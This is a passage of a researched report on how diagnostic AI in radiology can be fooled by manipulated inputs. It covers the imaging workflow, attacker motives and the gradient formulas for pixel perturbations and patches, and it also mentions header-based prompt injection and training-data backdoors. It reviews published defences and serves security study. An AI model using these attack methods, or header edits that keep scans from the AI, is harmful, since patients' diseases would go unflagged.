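# AI diagnostic systems in radiology and the safety risks of manipulated inputs

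## How AI reads scans and where its input can be altered

Radiologists diagnose disease from images of the inside of the body. These images come from X-ray machines, computed tomography (CT, which builds cross-sections from many X-ray measurements), magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) and mammography (X-ray examination of the breast). Over the past decade, hospitals have added software that analyses the same images. Some products mark suspicious spots for the radiologist, some move urgent scans up the reading queue, and the newest draft the written report. Nearly all of them use machine learning. Developers fitted a model to large numbers of images that already had a diagnosis, instead of writing rules for what a disease such as pneumonia looks like.

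The software relies only on the file it receives. If someone has altered that file, or a stray object has spoiled the image, the output can be wrong even when every machine in the chain works as designed. A manipulated input is a scan, or data sent with it, that someone has deliberately changed to alter the reading. Much of the risk depends on ordinary details of hospital computing, such as who can access the file and whether a person still looks at the scan after the software has finished.

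### One chest X-ray, from scanner to report

When a doctor orders a chest X-ray, the hospital needs six connected systems to handle it, according to *Creating a Medical Imaging Workflow Based on FHIR, DICOMweb, and SVG*: one each for ordering, scheduling, imaging, storing, viewing and reporting. The order travels in HL7, the standard format for clinical messages between hospital computers, and the X-ray machine fetches the patient's name and number from a list of scheduled examinations. Clerks, ward staff and anyone else with a login to the ordering system can change these details. A wrong patient number at this stage attaches a genuine image to the wrong person.

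Next the radiographer positions the patient and makes the exposure. The image can be altered at this stage without any computer skill. A necklace, a monitoring lead, a badly turned shoulder or a poor exposure setting will show up in it, and a patient could also bring an object into view deliberately. Besides the radiographer, the manufacturer's service engineers can often access the machine's software, sometimes remotely.

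The machine then writes the image as a DICOM file. *Secure near-lossless medical image compression and encryption* explains that DICOM is the standard file format and network protocol for medical images and their accompanying data. The pixel values hold the picture, and a header holds text fields such as the patient's name, the date, the body part and a description of the view. Someone can alter either part without changing the other. In *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging*, Eichelberg, Kleber and Kämmerer (2020) reviewed the available protections, including encrypted connections, encrypted headers and digital signatures that would expose a later change. If a hospital has not switched these on, a device on the network between scanner and archive could change the X-ray in transit.

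The PACS (picture archiving and communication system) stores scans and delivers them to the people and AI software that read them. Radiologists, hospital IT staff and the supplier's support team all have accounts on it, so anyone who steals one of their passwords has access too. *Information Hiding in the DICOM Message Service and Upper Layer Service* lists default accounts, unencrypted traffic and web server flaws as common weak points through which an outsider could view and modify images. Small practices often run free or cheap PACS software, which increases the risk.

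Some of these systems can be reached from the open internet. *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale* (2026) collects earlier counts. One internet-wide scan found 2,774 DICOM systems, 719 of them with no protection. In 2019, researchers at the security firm Greenbone could retrieve 24.3 million imaging studies. Sixty days later the total had risen to 35 million, even though 11 countries had taken all their open systems offline. A 2023 scan found 3,806 systems exposing more than 59 million patient records. Trend Micro's *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare* describes 3,627 exposed servers, and Rapid7's *Your MRI is Online* (2026) reports more than 30 in the United Kingdom.

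These numbers are probably too high, because decoy servers, which researchers run to observe attackers, answer a network scan just as real ones do. Rapid7 confirmed only that the British systems responded and did not try to open any records. The counts also mostly concern leaks, and being able to download an image does not mean being able to replace it. Still, they show that it is unsafe to assume medical images can be reached only from inside the hospital network.

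The PACS sends a copy of the X-ray to the AI server. *A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting* describes one working system, built for CT. The PACS forwards each finished study to a cloud server, which selects the algorithms, if any, to run on each series of images. The AI supplier and the cloud operator now also have access, and can change the model, its settings or its updates.

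The choice of algorithm often depends on header text. *Artificial intelligence for MRI diagnosis of joints* describes a hospital where staff can send scans to the AI server by hand, or the PACS can send them automatically when they meet preset criteria such as a particular header description. A person who edits that one text field may be able to keep a scan from reaching the AI. This is probably the easiest manipulation in the chain, since it requires no change to the pixels and no knowledge of the model. On a worklist that shows only positive flags, an X-ray that the AI never received looks the same as one that it cleared. Scans can also miss the AI by accident, because manufacturers fill in these descriptions differently. *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* notes that this variation makes it harder to identify the right images reliably.

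Results come back to the PACS as marks drawn over the image, as a PDF or as a structured DICOM report. In the cloud system for CT, the radiologist checks the overlays for quality, while the measurements pass through an HL7 router and a dictation macro inserts them into the report. An attacker who controls that return path can achieve the same effect as fooling the model by changing the message. The AI's result may also reorder the worklist, the queue from which radiologists pick their next scan. Finally, the radiologist reads the X-ray and signs a report, which goes to the doctor who asked for it. Anyone with a radiologist's login could alter the text at that point, but it could still be checked against the original image. An alteration made earlier in the process can't be checked this way unless somebody kept an untouched copy.

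### From pixels to a flag

The model receives the X-ray as a grid of numbers, one brightness value for each pixel. *Artificial Intelligence-Empowered Radiology* (Obuchowicz, Lasek and colleagues, 2025) describes the convolutional neural network as the standard tool for sorting such images. The network slides small filters across the grid. At each position, a filter multiplies the pixels beneath it by a set of weights and adds up the products, so it responds strongly to one local pattern, such as an edge. Later layers apply the same operation to the outputs of earlier ones and respond to larger structures. The final layer combines the results into a single sum, z.

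A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts that sum into a score between 0 and 1. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights step by step so that images labelled "disease" score high and images labelled "healthy" score low. The weights can reflect any pattern that helps separate the two labels, whether or not it is medically meaningful.

A threshold then converts the score into a decision. If the threshold is 0.5 and the patient's X-ray produces a sum of 0.4, the score is 0.60 and the software raises a flag. If something pushes the sum just below zero, the score falls below 0.5 and the software no longer raises a flag, even though the lung may look exactly the same in the image. A manufacturer can lower the threshold to catch more disease, but this also causes more false alarms.

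Other networks classify each pixel instead of the whole image, and so outline an organ or a tumour. Many products run several models in sequence. The first models remove irrelevant parts of the image, so an early error passes to every later model.

### The products and how widely hospitals use them

Regulators sort the software by what it does for the person reading the scan. Computer-aided detection (CADe) marks places that may be abnormal. Computer-aided diagnosis (CADx) characterises a finding, for instance by estimating how likely a breast lump is to be cancer. Computer-aided triage (CADt) moves suspected emergencies up the queue without marking anything for diagnosis. In September 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared a CADe product, DeepHealth's chest X-ray software. It runs on a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, according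 to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026).

Vision-language models take in images and text together and answer in text, so they can write "small effusion at the left base" where a CADe product would draw a box. An attacker can therefore manipulate the text input as well as the image, and testers no longer have a single output score to compare with a threshold. As of September 2026, the FDA had authorised no device that uses generative AI, according to Mesko (2026) in *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Two companies have announced that they received the FDA's breakthrough designation, which gives a company closer contact with the agency during review but does not permit sales. Aidoc announced its designation in June 2026, for software that drafts chest X-ray reports (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device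 Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026), and its rival Harrison.ai announced one in November (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026).

Mesko counted 1,614 AI devices on the FDA's list in September 2026, of which 1,230, or 76%, belong to radiology. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* put the list at 1,430 at the end of 2025. All but 61 of the 1,614 came through the 510(k) route, under which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The radiology total includes software that sharpens images or outlines organs, so fewer than 1,230 of the products look for disease. The total is also little evidence of benefit to patients. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only three devices to studies of outcomes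 such as deaths or readmissions.

The use of AI in radiology is harder to measure than its regulatory clearance. The best figures are British, because every clinical director of a radiology department there answers the census behind the Royal College of Radiologists' *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR*. In 2025, 75% of departments used AI, up from 69% a year earlier. 58% used it to help radiologists identify features on scans, and 11% used it to draft reports. These are shares of departments, so a department that uses AI on one type of scan counts the same as one that uses it on all types.

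American figures are patchier. *Private equity ownership and artificial intelligence adoption by hospitals* (Friebel, Arnold and colleagues, 2026) analysed a 2024 survey of hospitals. About a third of the responding not-for-profit hospitals had fully integrated some form of clinical AI, compared with 7% of for-profit hospitals not owned by private equity. Only 53% of the hospitals responded, and "clinical" AI included many uses other than imaging. AuntMinnie's *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice* describes a survey in which about 47% of 215 breast radiologists had put cancer-detection AI into use.

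### What the accuracy figures mean

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases a reader flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases it clears. Suppose software with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity reads 10,000 chest X-rays, 1% of them from patients with the disease.

| | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |
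| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The positive predictive value is the share of flags that are correct, which here is 90 out of 1,080, or 8.3%. Eleven out of twelve flags are false alarms, even though the software is 90% accurate, because the disease is rare. If 10% of the patients had it, the same software would produce 900 true flags and 900 false ones, so half of its flags would be correct.

False alarms take up radiologists' time. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medicine and imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection and triage software can slow radiologists down, "because we need to track down all of the detections". False alarms also make a manipulated scan harder to notice, since a radiologist who dismisses eleven of every twelve flags has little reason to find another odd one suspicious.

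The negative predictive value, the share of unflagged X-rays that really are free of the disease, is 8,910 out of 8,920, or 99.9%. Software that never flagged anything would reach 99% on the same patients, so this figure is less reassuring than it sounds. If someone altered ten of the ninety X-rays that the software would have caught, so that it no longer flagged them, the misses would double from 10 to 20 and sensitivity would drop from 90% to 80%. The number of flags would fall only from 1,080 to 1,070, and the negative predictive value only from 99.89% to 99.78%, so a hospital that watches totals would have almost no chance of noticing.

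When the software misses a disease, the harm to the patient depends on what happens to the unflagged scan. With CADe, a radiologist still reads the X-ray and may well find the disease, although a radiologist who has come to trust the software may look less carefully.

When triage software misses a diseased patient, that patient waits longer. If all 10,000 X-rays are waiting at once and radiologists read the 1,080 flagged ones first, a correctly flagged patient is, on average, at about place 540 in the queue. A missed patient is at about place 5,540, some 540 places further back than without the software. In a real department, new flagged scans keep arriving and moving ahead of unflagged ones, so missed patients can fall even further behind. The delay matters more when queues are long. The time from scan to reading for US outpatients rose 27% between 2023 and 2024, according to a study of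 2.9 million Medicare examinations summarised in Imaging Technology News' *Study Reveals Imaging Interpretation Turnaround Time Continues to Rise* (2026).

Altered scans are most dangerous for patients whose scans no radiologist will read. Blake (2026), in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*, reported that the breast-screening company Vara won European certification in September 2026 for software that reports normal screening mammograms across 32 countries with no direct review by a radiologist. A sensible manufacturer would set a very low threshold for sending doubtful scans to a person. That protects against ordinary borderline errors, but much less against a scan that someone has altered so that the software finds nothing doubtful. The next chance to catch the cancer may then be the patient's next screening round, or when she develops symptoms.

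### Who would alter a scan, and why

Input can mislead a diagnostic model in several ways. An adversarial perturbation is a small pixel change, computed to make a model give a wrong answer, that may be invisible to a person. Forged anatomy is a scan in which someone has used image-generating software to add or erase a tumour or other finding, to mislead both the radiologist and the AI. Text hidden in the image or file header can work as a prompt injection, which a vision-language model treats as an instruction from its user. Planted training data can leave a backdoor that makes the finished model err whenever a chosen trigger appears in a scan. Even without an attacker, artefacts such as a tube or one hospital's style of lettering mislead a model that learned to treat them as signs of disease.

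A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can access. *Adversarial artificial intelligence in radiology* (Dietrich, Gong and Patlas, 2025) sorts attacks by the attacker's knowledge and goals, by timing, and by how many times the attacker has to run the computation. The attacker's knowledge can range from the model's full weights to only its outputs. The attacker can tamper with the training data, months or years before any patient is involved, or later with a patient's own scan. An experiment in which the attacker has the weights and can change any pixel may reveal little about the risk at a hospital where an outsider has no access to the weights or the scans.

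The literature proposes several motives for altering scans, each requiring a different kind of change. Insurance fraud, which *Information Hiding in the DICOM Message Service and Upper Layer Service* also singles out, usually involves adding signs of disease that the patient does not have, so that a clinic can bill for treatment or a policyholder can make a claim. In litigation, a claimant might add an injury, and a defendant might erase a tumour that a radiologist overlooked from the old scan. Someone with a stake in a drug trial could make treated patients' tumours look a few millimetres smaller on scans, which would require many small, consistent changes. A saboteur or extortionist could introduce any errors, as long as there were enough to make a hospital stop trusting its archive. Someone who wanted to harm one patient, such as a politician, could remove the disease from a single scan.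 These motives are hypothetical and are not drawn from convictions.

Most attackers with this much access probably have easier options than altering scans. Criminals who reach a PACS can encrypt it and demand a ransom, and an insider can simply edit the report. Mass manipulation of scans for money therefore looks less likely than plain ransomware. Altering the image makes more sense when the attacker needs the deception to last. Staff will notice a ransom demand within minutes, and anyone who compares an edited report with its image can see that they don't match. If the image itself has been convincingly altered, an honest radiologist will sign the wrong conclusion, and a second opinion from the same file will tend to confirm it.

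Adding disease to a scan also attracts more scrutiny than removing it. The AI flags an invented finding, a radiologist reviews it, and further tests usually follow before anyone operates. When a finding has been removed, the scan moves down the queue or, under autonomous reporting, never reaches a radiologist.

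## Pixel changes too small to see: attacks on X-ray and CT classifiers

An adversarial perturbation can stop an AI from flagging a scan as suspicious, even though a radiologist who opens the scan still sees the disease plainly. Computer scientists described the effect in ordinary pictures in 2013, and a group at Harvard and MIT tried it on medical images in 2018.

### The 2018 experiment

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) built three classifiers modelled on well-known medical systems of the time. One detected pneumothorax, air that has leaked around a lung and collapsed it, in chest X-rays. The other two detected diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs and melanoma in close-up photographs of skin. The team started each classifier from ResNet-50, a standard network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday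 photographs, and trained it further on public medical images.

They attacked each model in two ways. In one, they computed a separate pattern of tiny changes for every test image, in 20 steps, with no pixel moving by more than 0.02. In the other, they computed a single conspicuous patch and pasted it onto every image. They built each attack once from the target model's own weights and once on a second model of the same design, which they had trained independently. As a control, they pasted in patches made from real images that the model had scored as highly typical of the wrong class. The chest X-ray results were:

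| Test images | Accuracy | AUROC | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 94.9% | 0.937 | 96.1% |
| Invisible change, target's weights known | 0% | 0.000 | 100% |
| Invisible change, built on the second model | 15.1% | 0.014 | 92.6% |
| Patch, target's weights known | 0% | 0.000 | 98.8% |
| Patch, built on the second model | 9.7% | 0.004 | 83.3% |
| Patch from a real image (control) | 92.1% | 0.539 | 95.8% |

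AUROC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. A value near zero means the attack almost completely reversed the ranking. In the control, a patch from a real image barely reduced accuracy but lowered the AUROC to 0.539, so covering part of the X-ray was enough to remove most of the model's ability to tell diseased images from healthy ones. This loss didn't show in the accuracy figure, presumably because most of the test images were healthy.

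The retinal and skin models' accuracy also fell to 0% when the attack used their own weights, and to 0.01% and 37.9% respectively when it used the second model. A shorter article in *Science* followed in 2019, and much of the later literature builds on this work. However, the tests used research models, and the experimenters could put altered pixels directly into the input.

### How an attacker computes the change

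Attacking a model uses the same calculation as training it. During training, an algorithm computes the loss, L, which measures how wrong the model's answer is, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image's pixels to increase the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image, written ∇ₓL, contains one number per pixel, which is how fast the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter.

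The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), uses only the sign of each of those numbers:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here x is the original image, y is its correct label and ε is the size of the change. The attack makes each pixel brighter or darker by ε, whichever raises the loss. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the image has 256 grey levels, one level is 1/255, so ε = 4/255 changes each pixel by four levels.

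Projected gradient descent repeats this in smaller steps of size α, and recalculates the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

The projection, Π, keeps every pixel within ε of its original value. Projected gradient descent takes more computing than the single-step method, but it is a stronger attack. In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) tested both methods on chest X-rays with ε at only 0.3/255. The single step reduced the model's accuracy to 16%, and projected gradient descent reduced it to 0.56%.

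A model with no hidden layers shows how such small changes add up. Suppose it multiplies each of the 50,176 pixels of a 224-by-224 X-ray by a weight and adds up the products to get z, which the standard formula then turns into a probability. The weights average 0.001 in absolute value. To lower z, the attacker darkens every pixel that has a positive weight and brightens every pixel that has a negative one. At 4/255 per pixel, z falls by

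50,176 × 0.001 × 4/255 ≈ 0.79

An X-ray with a 62% probability of disease has a logit z of about 0.49. The pixel change lowers z to about −0.30 and the probability to 43%, so a classifier with a 50% threshold no longer flags the X-ray.

Random noise of the same strength would have almost no effect on z because the changes to individual pixels mostly cancel out. If all the weights have the same size and each pixel moves up or down by 4/255 at random, z typically shifts by about 0.0035. This is smaller than the shift from the attack by a factor of 224, the square root of the number of pixels (50,176). A model can therefore perform well on images from a noisy scanner and still misclassify images altered by an attacker.

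The same arithmetic gives the smallest change that works. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, shows that for linear classifiers this change per pixel is proportional to the size of z divided by the sum of the absolute weights. In the example, 0.49 divided by 50.2 is just under 0.01, so changing each pixel by two and a half grey levels would bring the X-ray down to the threshold. An X-ray with a 99% probability of disease would need a change of about 23 levels, which a radiologist might well notice.

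Deep networks misclassify images after much smaller changes than that, even when their confidence is high, so the linear account can't be the whole explanation. The account implies that a network should behave linearly between an image and its attacked version. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this directly and found that networks were less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction.

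Another explanation is that the models learn nonrobust features, which are patterns that help predict the diagnosis but that a tiny change can reverse. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026), models that relied on such features fell to 0% balanced accuracy (the average of the per-class accuracies) under a strong attack at 4/255. On this view, the models are vulnerable partly because they use features that make them more accurate, so a developer who removes those features also removes real information about the diagnosis.

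### What the attacker has to know

The zeros in the table above come from white-box attacks, in which the attacker has the model's weights and can compute the gradient exactly. Few people outside the supplier have a commercial product's weights, although anyone can download those of many research models.

In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the target model's weights, so the usual method is to train a substitute model, alter an image to fool it, and hope that the image also fools the target. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, consider black-box attacks the most realistic case for medical software. They note that earlier black-box studies of medical images had trained the substitute and the target on the same data, which favours the attacker. In their tests on retinal photographs, chest X-rays and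 lymph node slides, attacks transferred considerably less well when the two models were trained on different data, and even less well when the network designs also differed. Pre-training both models on ImageNet could increase transfer dramatically.

A product that a company trained on private scans, with its own network design, is therefore harder to attack than the 15.1% in the 2018 experiment suggests. Bortsova and colleagues advise developers not to rely only on standard networks and public datasets, and not to disclose design specifications. But doctors and regulators want to know how a product works, which is why Finlayson and colleagues expected most medical designs to become public.

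Instead of building a substitute model, an attacker can send the real one many slightly different images and watch how its score changes. *Digital Watermarking as an Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Analysis* cites a test on scans from a US lung-screening trial in which the fast gradient sign method, with access to the model's weights, cut accuracy by 36%, while a black-box attack that altered a single pixel cut it by 2–3%. Attacks that rely on repeated queries can take many of them, and in a hospital each query would be another scan passing through the AI server, so a log of incoming studies should reveal them.

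A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern that an attacker computes in advance and adds to every image, so malicious software with access to the images would need no gradient and no knowledge of the individual patient. *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification* (Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto, 2021) tested this on seven network designs. A nearly invisible pattern changed the answer on 49% to 82% of chest X-rays, depending on the design, while random patterns of the same strength changed 2% to 7%. Even a rate near 50% meant that the model was putting almost every X-ray in the same class, because the test set was half pneumonia and half healthy. Patterns designed to produce a "normal" result could make the models give that label to at least 94% of the X-rays.

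However, when Hirano and colleagues used a pattern computed for one model design against the others, it changed only about 10% of answers on average. Lack of medical data is less of an obstacle. Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022), in *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, computed patterns from everyday photographs. These worked because the medical models had started from a network trained on photographs. *Simple black-box universal adversarial attacks on medical image classification* (2021) shows how to produce universal patterns, including for chest X-rays, without using the target's weights.

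### Are medical images easier to attack than photographs?

Ma and colleagues concluded that medical image classifiers are easier to attack than photograph classifiers. Projected gradient descent reduced their chest X-ray model's accuracy from 94% to 0% while changing each pixel by at most 1/255 of the intensity range (ε = 1/255). They wrote that attacks on photographs often need an ε above 8/255. They gave two reasons for the difference. Medical images have fine texture over much of their area, which gives an attacker more pixels where a small change affects the output. The more important reason is that a network designed to sort photographs into a thousand categories is far larger than it needs to be to choose between "pneumothorax" and "no finding", and this excess size makes the loss rise very steeply with small changes to an image.

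The comparison is uneven, though, because the figure for photographs comes from targeted attacks, in which the attacker has to steer the model to one chosen wrong category, while Ma and colleagues accepted any wrong answer. With two categories, there is only one wrong answer to reach. When any error counted, their chest X-ray models with three or four categories were somewhat easier to fool than the model with two, so a photograph classifier with a thousand might be easier still. Their chest X-ray model was also poor, with an AUC (the same measure as AUROC) of 61% on untouched images, not far above guessing, so its failures are limited evidence about how easily a good model could be fooled.

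Joel, Umrao and colleagues (2021) ran a fairer test in *Using Adversarial Images to Assess the Stability of Deep Learning Models*, using the same network design and attacks throughout. A pixel change of 0.002 lowered the accuracy of their lung CT and mammography models by 48 and 49 percentage points. It lowered the accuracy of a model trained on small colour photographs by 4 points and barely affected one trained on handwritten digits. Part of that gap may reflect image size, since the photographs measure only 32 by 32 pixels and larger images give an attacker more pixels whose small changes can add up. Medical images seem no harder to attack than photographs, but it remains unproven that they are much easier.

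Joel and colleagues also reported accuracies at a change of 0.004. *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, a 2023 follow-up by Joel, Avesta and colleagues, is the source of the starting accuracies below and gives a slightly different MRI result.

| Scan | Accuracy before | Accuracy at 0.004 |
|---|---|---|
| Lung CT | 75.4% | 25.6% |
| Mammography | 76.4% | 23.9% |
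| Brain MRI | 92.4% | 6.4% (2021), 7.65% (2023) |

The two numbers in each row add up to roughly 100%, as one would expect if the attack reversed nearly every answer, including the wrong ones. A CT model that was wrong on about a quarter of the images would then be right on about a quarter after the attack. The MRI model had more right answers for the attack to reverse, so its figure doesn't show that MRI is more fragile than CT.

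### Detection and localisation in a CT phantom

Software that marks findings has to get both the label and the position right. In *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026) attacked both outputs of a network that estimates how well people can see a faint object in a CT image. The network is meant to help physicists choose a low radiation dose that still gives usable scans, and is not a diagnostic product. The images showed a phantom, a plastic block containing cylinders 3 to 7 mm wide that stand out only slightly from their surroundings. Human observers had graded each image from 0 (no object) to 3 (object certainly present) and pointed to where they saw the object. One part of the network predicts the grade and another predicts the position.

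Attacks on the grade using the fast gradient sign method succeeded on up to 75% of images, at strengths that Balli and colleagues judged invisible. Attacks on localisation succeeded less often, about 25% of the time with small changes and 42% with moderate ones. The team thinks this is probably because the U-Net design preserves information about where things are.

The advantage disappeared under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches step by step for the smallest change that produces an error. It succeeded on 52% of images for the grade and 55% for the position, with less visible changes. Testing only with the quick method would have made the position marks seem safer than they are.

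These rates need careful interpretation. Any change of grade counted as a success, so an image that dropped from 3 to 2 counted as much as one where the object vanished. Cylinders in a plastic block are also a much simpler scene than a patient's chest or abdomen.

### Defences and what they cost

Adversarial training is the best-tested defence. The developer attacks the model throughout training and adds the altered images, correctly labelled, to the training data. Balli and colleagues gave clean and altered images equal weight and cut the success rate of the Carlini–Wagner attack on the grade from 52% to 7%, or to 13% when they also trained the network to protect the position. The network still performed its ordinary task as well as before.

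The altered images used to retrain a classifier have to be made during the retraining. In preliminary experiments, Balli and colleagues retrained their network on altered images made beforehand and saw no benefit. This gives reason to doubt the defence in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026), which uses an image generator to make altered X-rays and then retrains the classifier on a collection of them.

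Other groups have lost accuracy on unaltered images when they added this protection, and *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) describes such a loss as typical. *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks* proposes combining adversarial training with dual batch normalisation to improve diagnosis. Dual batch normalisation normally means keeping separate internal statistics for clean and altered images. Any loss of accuracy affects every patient, while the protection benefits only those whose scans someone attacks. Finlayson and colleagues called this an ethical conundrum and asked developers to quantify the trade-off.

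Knowing that a model was adversarially trained helps an attacker less than one might expect, because the training already assumes an attacker with full access to the weights. However, it protects only against certain sizes and types of change. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, an adversarially trained model had 84% balanced accuracy on clean images from a chest X-ray benchmark and 74% under a strong attack at 4/255. But Balli and colleagues' retrained network still failed on about 60% of images at a change of around 0.1.

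Universal patterns, which apply the same pixel changes to every image, are also a problem. Hirano and colleagues retrained a chest X-ray classifier for five rounds, but could still compute a new pattern that changed 47% of its answers, down from 82%. The classifier labeled most of the attacked X-rays normal. Retraining worked much better against patterns designed to make every X-ray look like pneumonia, which is the less dangerous error.

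With certified robustness, the developer proves, rather than tests, that no change of up to ε per pixel can alter the answer for a given image. The proof is simple in the linear example. A change of up to 4/255 per pixel can't move z by more than 0.79, so no change of that size can alter the answer for an X-ray with a probability above 69% or below 31%. For a deep network, software has to track the range of values that each layer could produce. The estimated ranges are a little too wide at every layer and the excess builds up, so developers usually have to train the network specially to get a useful guarantee, which tends to lower its accuracy.

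The guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows everything about the defence, but it covers only changes smaller than ε, so it does not protect against a patch or a forged tumour. In 2018 Finlayson and colleagues judged that such proofs worked only on small datasets or with insufficient accuracy. Randomised smoothing, a later technique, scales better. The model classifies many copies of the image with random noise added, and a clear majority for one result yields a guarantee. A drawback for radiology is that the noise could hide a small nodule.

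Input purification tries to clean the image before it reaches the model. An autoencoder, for example, compresses the X-ray into a short code and rebuilds it, ideally losing the attacker's pattern in the process. The gains so far are modest. In *Auto encoder-based defense mechanism against popular adversarial attacks in deep learning*, attacks cut accuracy on chest X-rays by up to 67%, and the autoencoder restored up to 16%. Hirano and colleagues note that rebuilding an image can also introduce artefacts that cause new errors. It may smooth away faint signs of disease as well. An attacker who knows about the autoencoder can treat it as the first layers of the model and compute the gradient through both.

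The last option is to leave the model as it is and add a detector that rejects altered images. Ma and colleagues found this surprisingly easy. Their best detectors used the network's internal activity and reached an AUC above 98% against every attack they tried, and one trained on only a single kind of attack recognised the other three. They explain that the attacks disturbed large areas outside the disease, which made the internal activity very different from that of an ordinary scan.

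Joel and colleagues compared detection with adversarial training on test sets in which half the images were clean and half were altered at 0.004. All values are accuracies, and the first column is for clean images only.

| Scan | Clean images | No defence | Detector | Adversarial training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung CT | 75.4% | 50.6% | 75.6% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Mammography | 76.4% | 50.2% | 76.4% | 66.6% | 70.4% |
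| Brain MRI | 92.4% | 50.0% | 74.1% | 87.9% | 80.0% |

The detector restored the model's normal accuracy on the remaining CT and mammography images, but not on MRI, because it missed altered scans, discarded clean ones, or both. Combining the two defences helped only with CT. Detectors also missed very small changes more often than larger ones, although the small changes did less harm.

Testing a detector on equal numbers of altered and clean scans makes it look more useful than it would be where altered scans are rare. If one scan in 10,000 is altered, a detector that catches it but wrongly rejects 1% of clean scans raises about 100 false alarms for each real one, and staff would soon stop checking the alarms.

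Detectors also perform poorly when the attacker knows about them, because the attacker can add the detector's output to the loss and search for an image that fools both the detector and the classifier. Bortsova and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, wrote that almost all proposed countermeasures stop only some attacks, hardly work against very small changes, or fail once the attacker is aware of them. Ma and colleagues did not test their detectors against an attacker trying to evade them, and they suggested that attacks confined to the diseased area might be harder to spot. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LatAtk*, have since built such an attack, which outlines the lesion and then changes only the pixels inside it. So far they have tested it on skin and retinal images, but not on X-rays or CT.

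### Getting the altered image to the model

There is a good case that these attacks matter little in practice. An attacker needs access to the images between the scanner and the AI, where the pixels can be changed, and needs the model's weights or a close substitute. Few outsiders have both, and those who do usually have easier options. Ma and colleagues concede that the changes have "very limited impact" on diagnosis when medical experts are involved, because an expert still sees the disease.

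Finlayson and colleagues reply that the attacker may be the person who supplies the image, and so wouldn't need to break into anything. They describe a dermatologist who wants an insurer's algorithm to approve unnecessary operations, a drug company whose trial depends on an algorithm's measurement of tumours, and an insurer that wants fewer patients to qualify for eye surgery. If the attacker submitted another patient's scan, software could detect the swap by comparing it with the right patient's earlier images, since scans are almost as individual as fingerprints. A perturbed scan would pass that check because it shows the right patient.

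This reply holds only where an organisation lets an algorithm decide something valuable using images from someone with a stake in the result. In 2018, that was a prediction about what insurers and regulators would do. In hospitals, invisible changes seem a minor risk where a radiologist reads every scan promptly, and a more serious one where an algorithm triages scans or reports on them autonomously.

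The pattern also has to keep working after the image is processed for the model. Ma and colleagues altered images already cropped to the network's input size, and Balli and colleagues worked on images already reduced to 256 by 256 pixels, so neither experiment shows what happens to a pattern added to the original file in the archive.

Rounding can erase very small changes when an image is saved. If an attacker adds 0.3 of a grey level to a pixel and saves the image with 256 whole levels, the value rounds back to the original. Ma and colleagues' success at 0.3/255 therefore applies only to an attacker who can change the numbers after the software has opened the file. They had also rescaled pixel values to run from −1 to 1, and if they measured their changes on that scale, even 1/255 is only half a grey level. But rounding alone is a weak defence. In *Now You See It, Now You Dont* (2021), a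 study of microscope slides, every attack succeeded at the smallest change that still altered a stored pixel value. Many radiology files also use 4,096 levels instead of 256, so an attacker can store changes sixteen times finer.

In CT, windowing can weaken an attack. A CT scan records density in Hounsfield units, and software maps a chosen range of them, the window, onto the grey levels. In a soft-tissue window 400 units wide, a change of four grey levels (4/255) is about 6 units. In a lung window 1,500 units wide, those 6 units amount to only one grey level, so a pattern designed for the soft-tissue window loses almost three quarters of its strength. Attackers don't face this obstacle if the software feeds the original Hounsfield values to the model, whatever window the radiologist uses.

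Resizing averages neighbouring pixels, so a pattern that alternates between brighter and darker from one pixel to the next would largely cancel out. An attacker who knows the resizing method can avoid this by changing every pixel in a block by the same amount, which averaging preserves. Lossless compression leaves the pattern intact, but lossy compression discards fine detail, probably including some of the pattern.

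An attacker who is unsure about these steps can prepare for a range of them. Finlayson and colleagues made their patches this way, by choosing the patch p that maximised an average:

E[log P(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t))]

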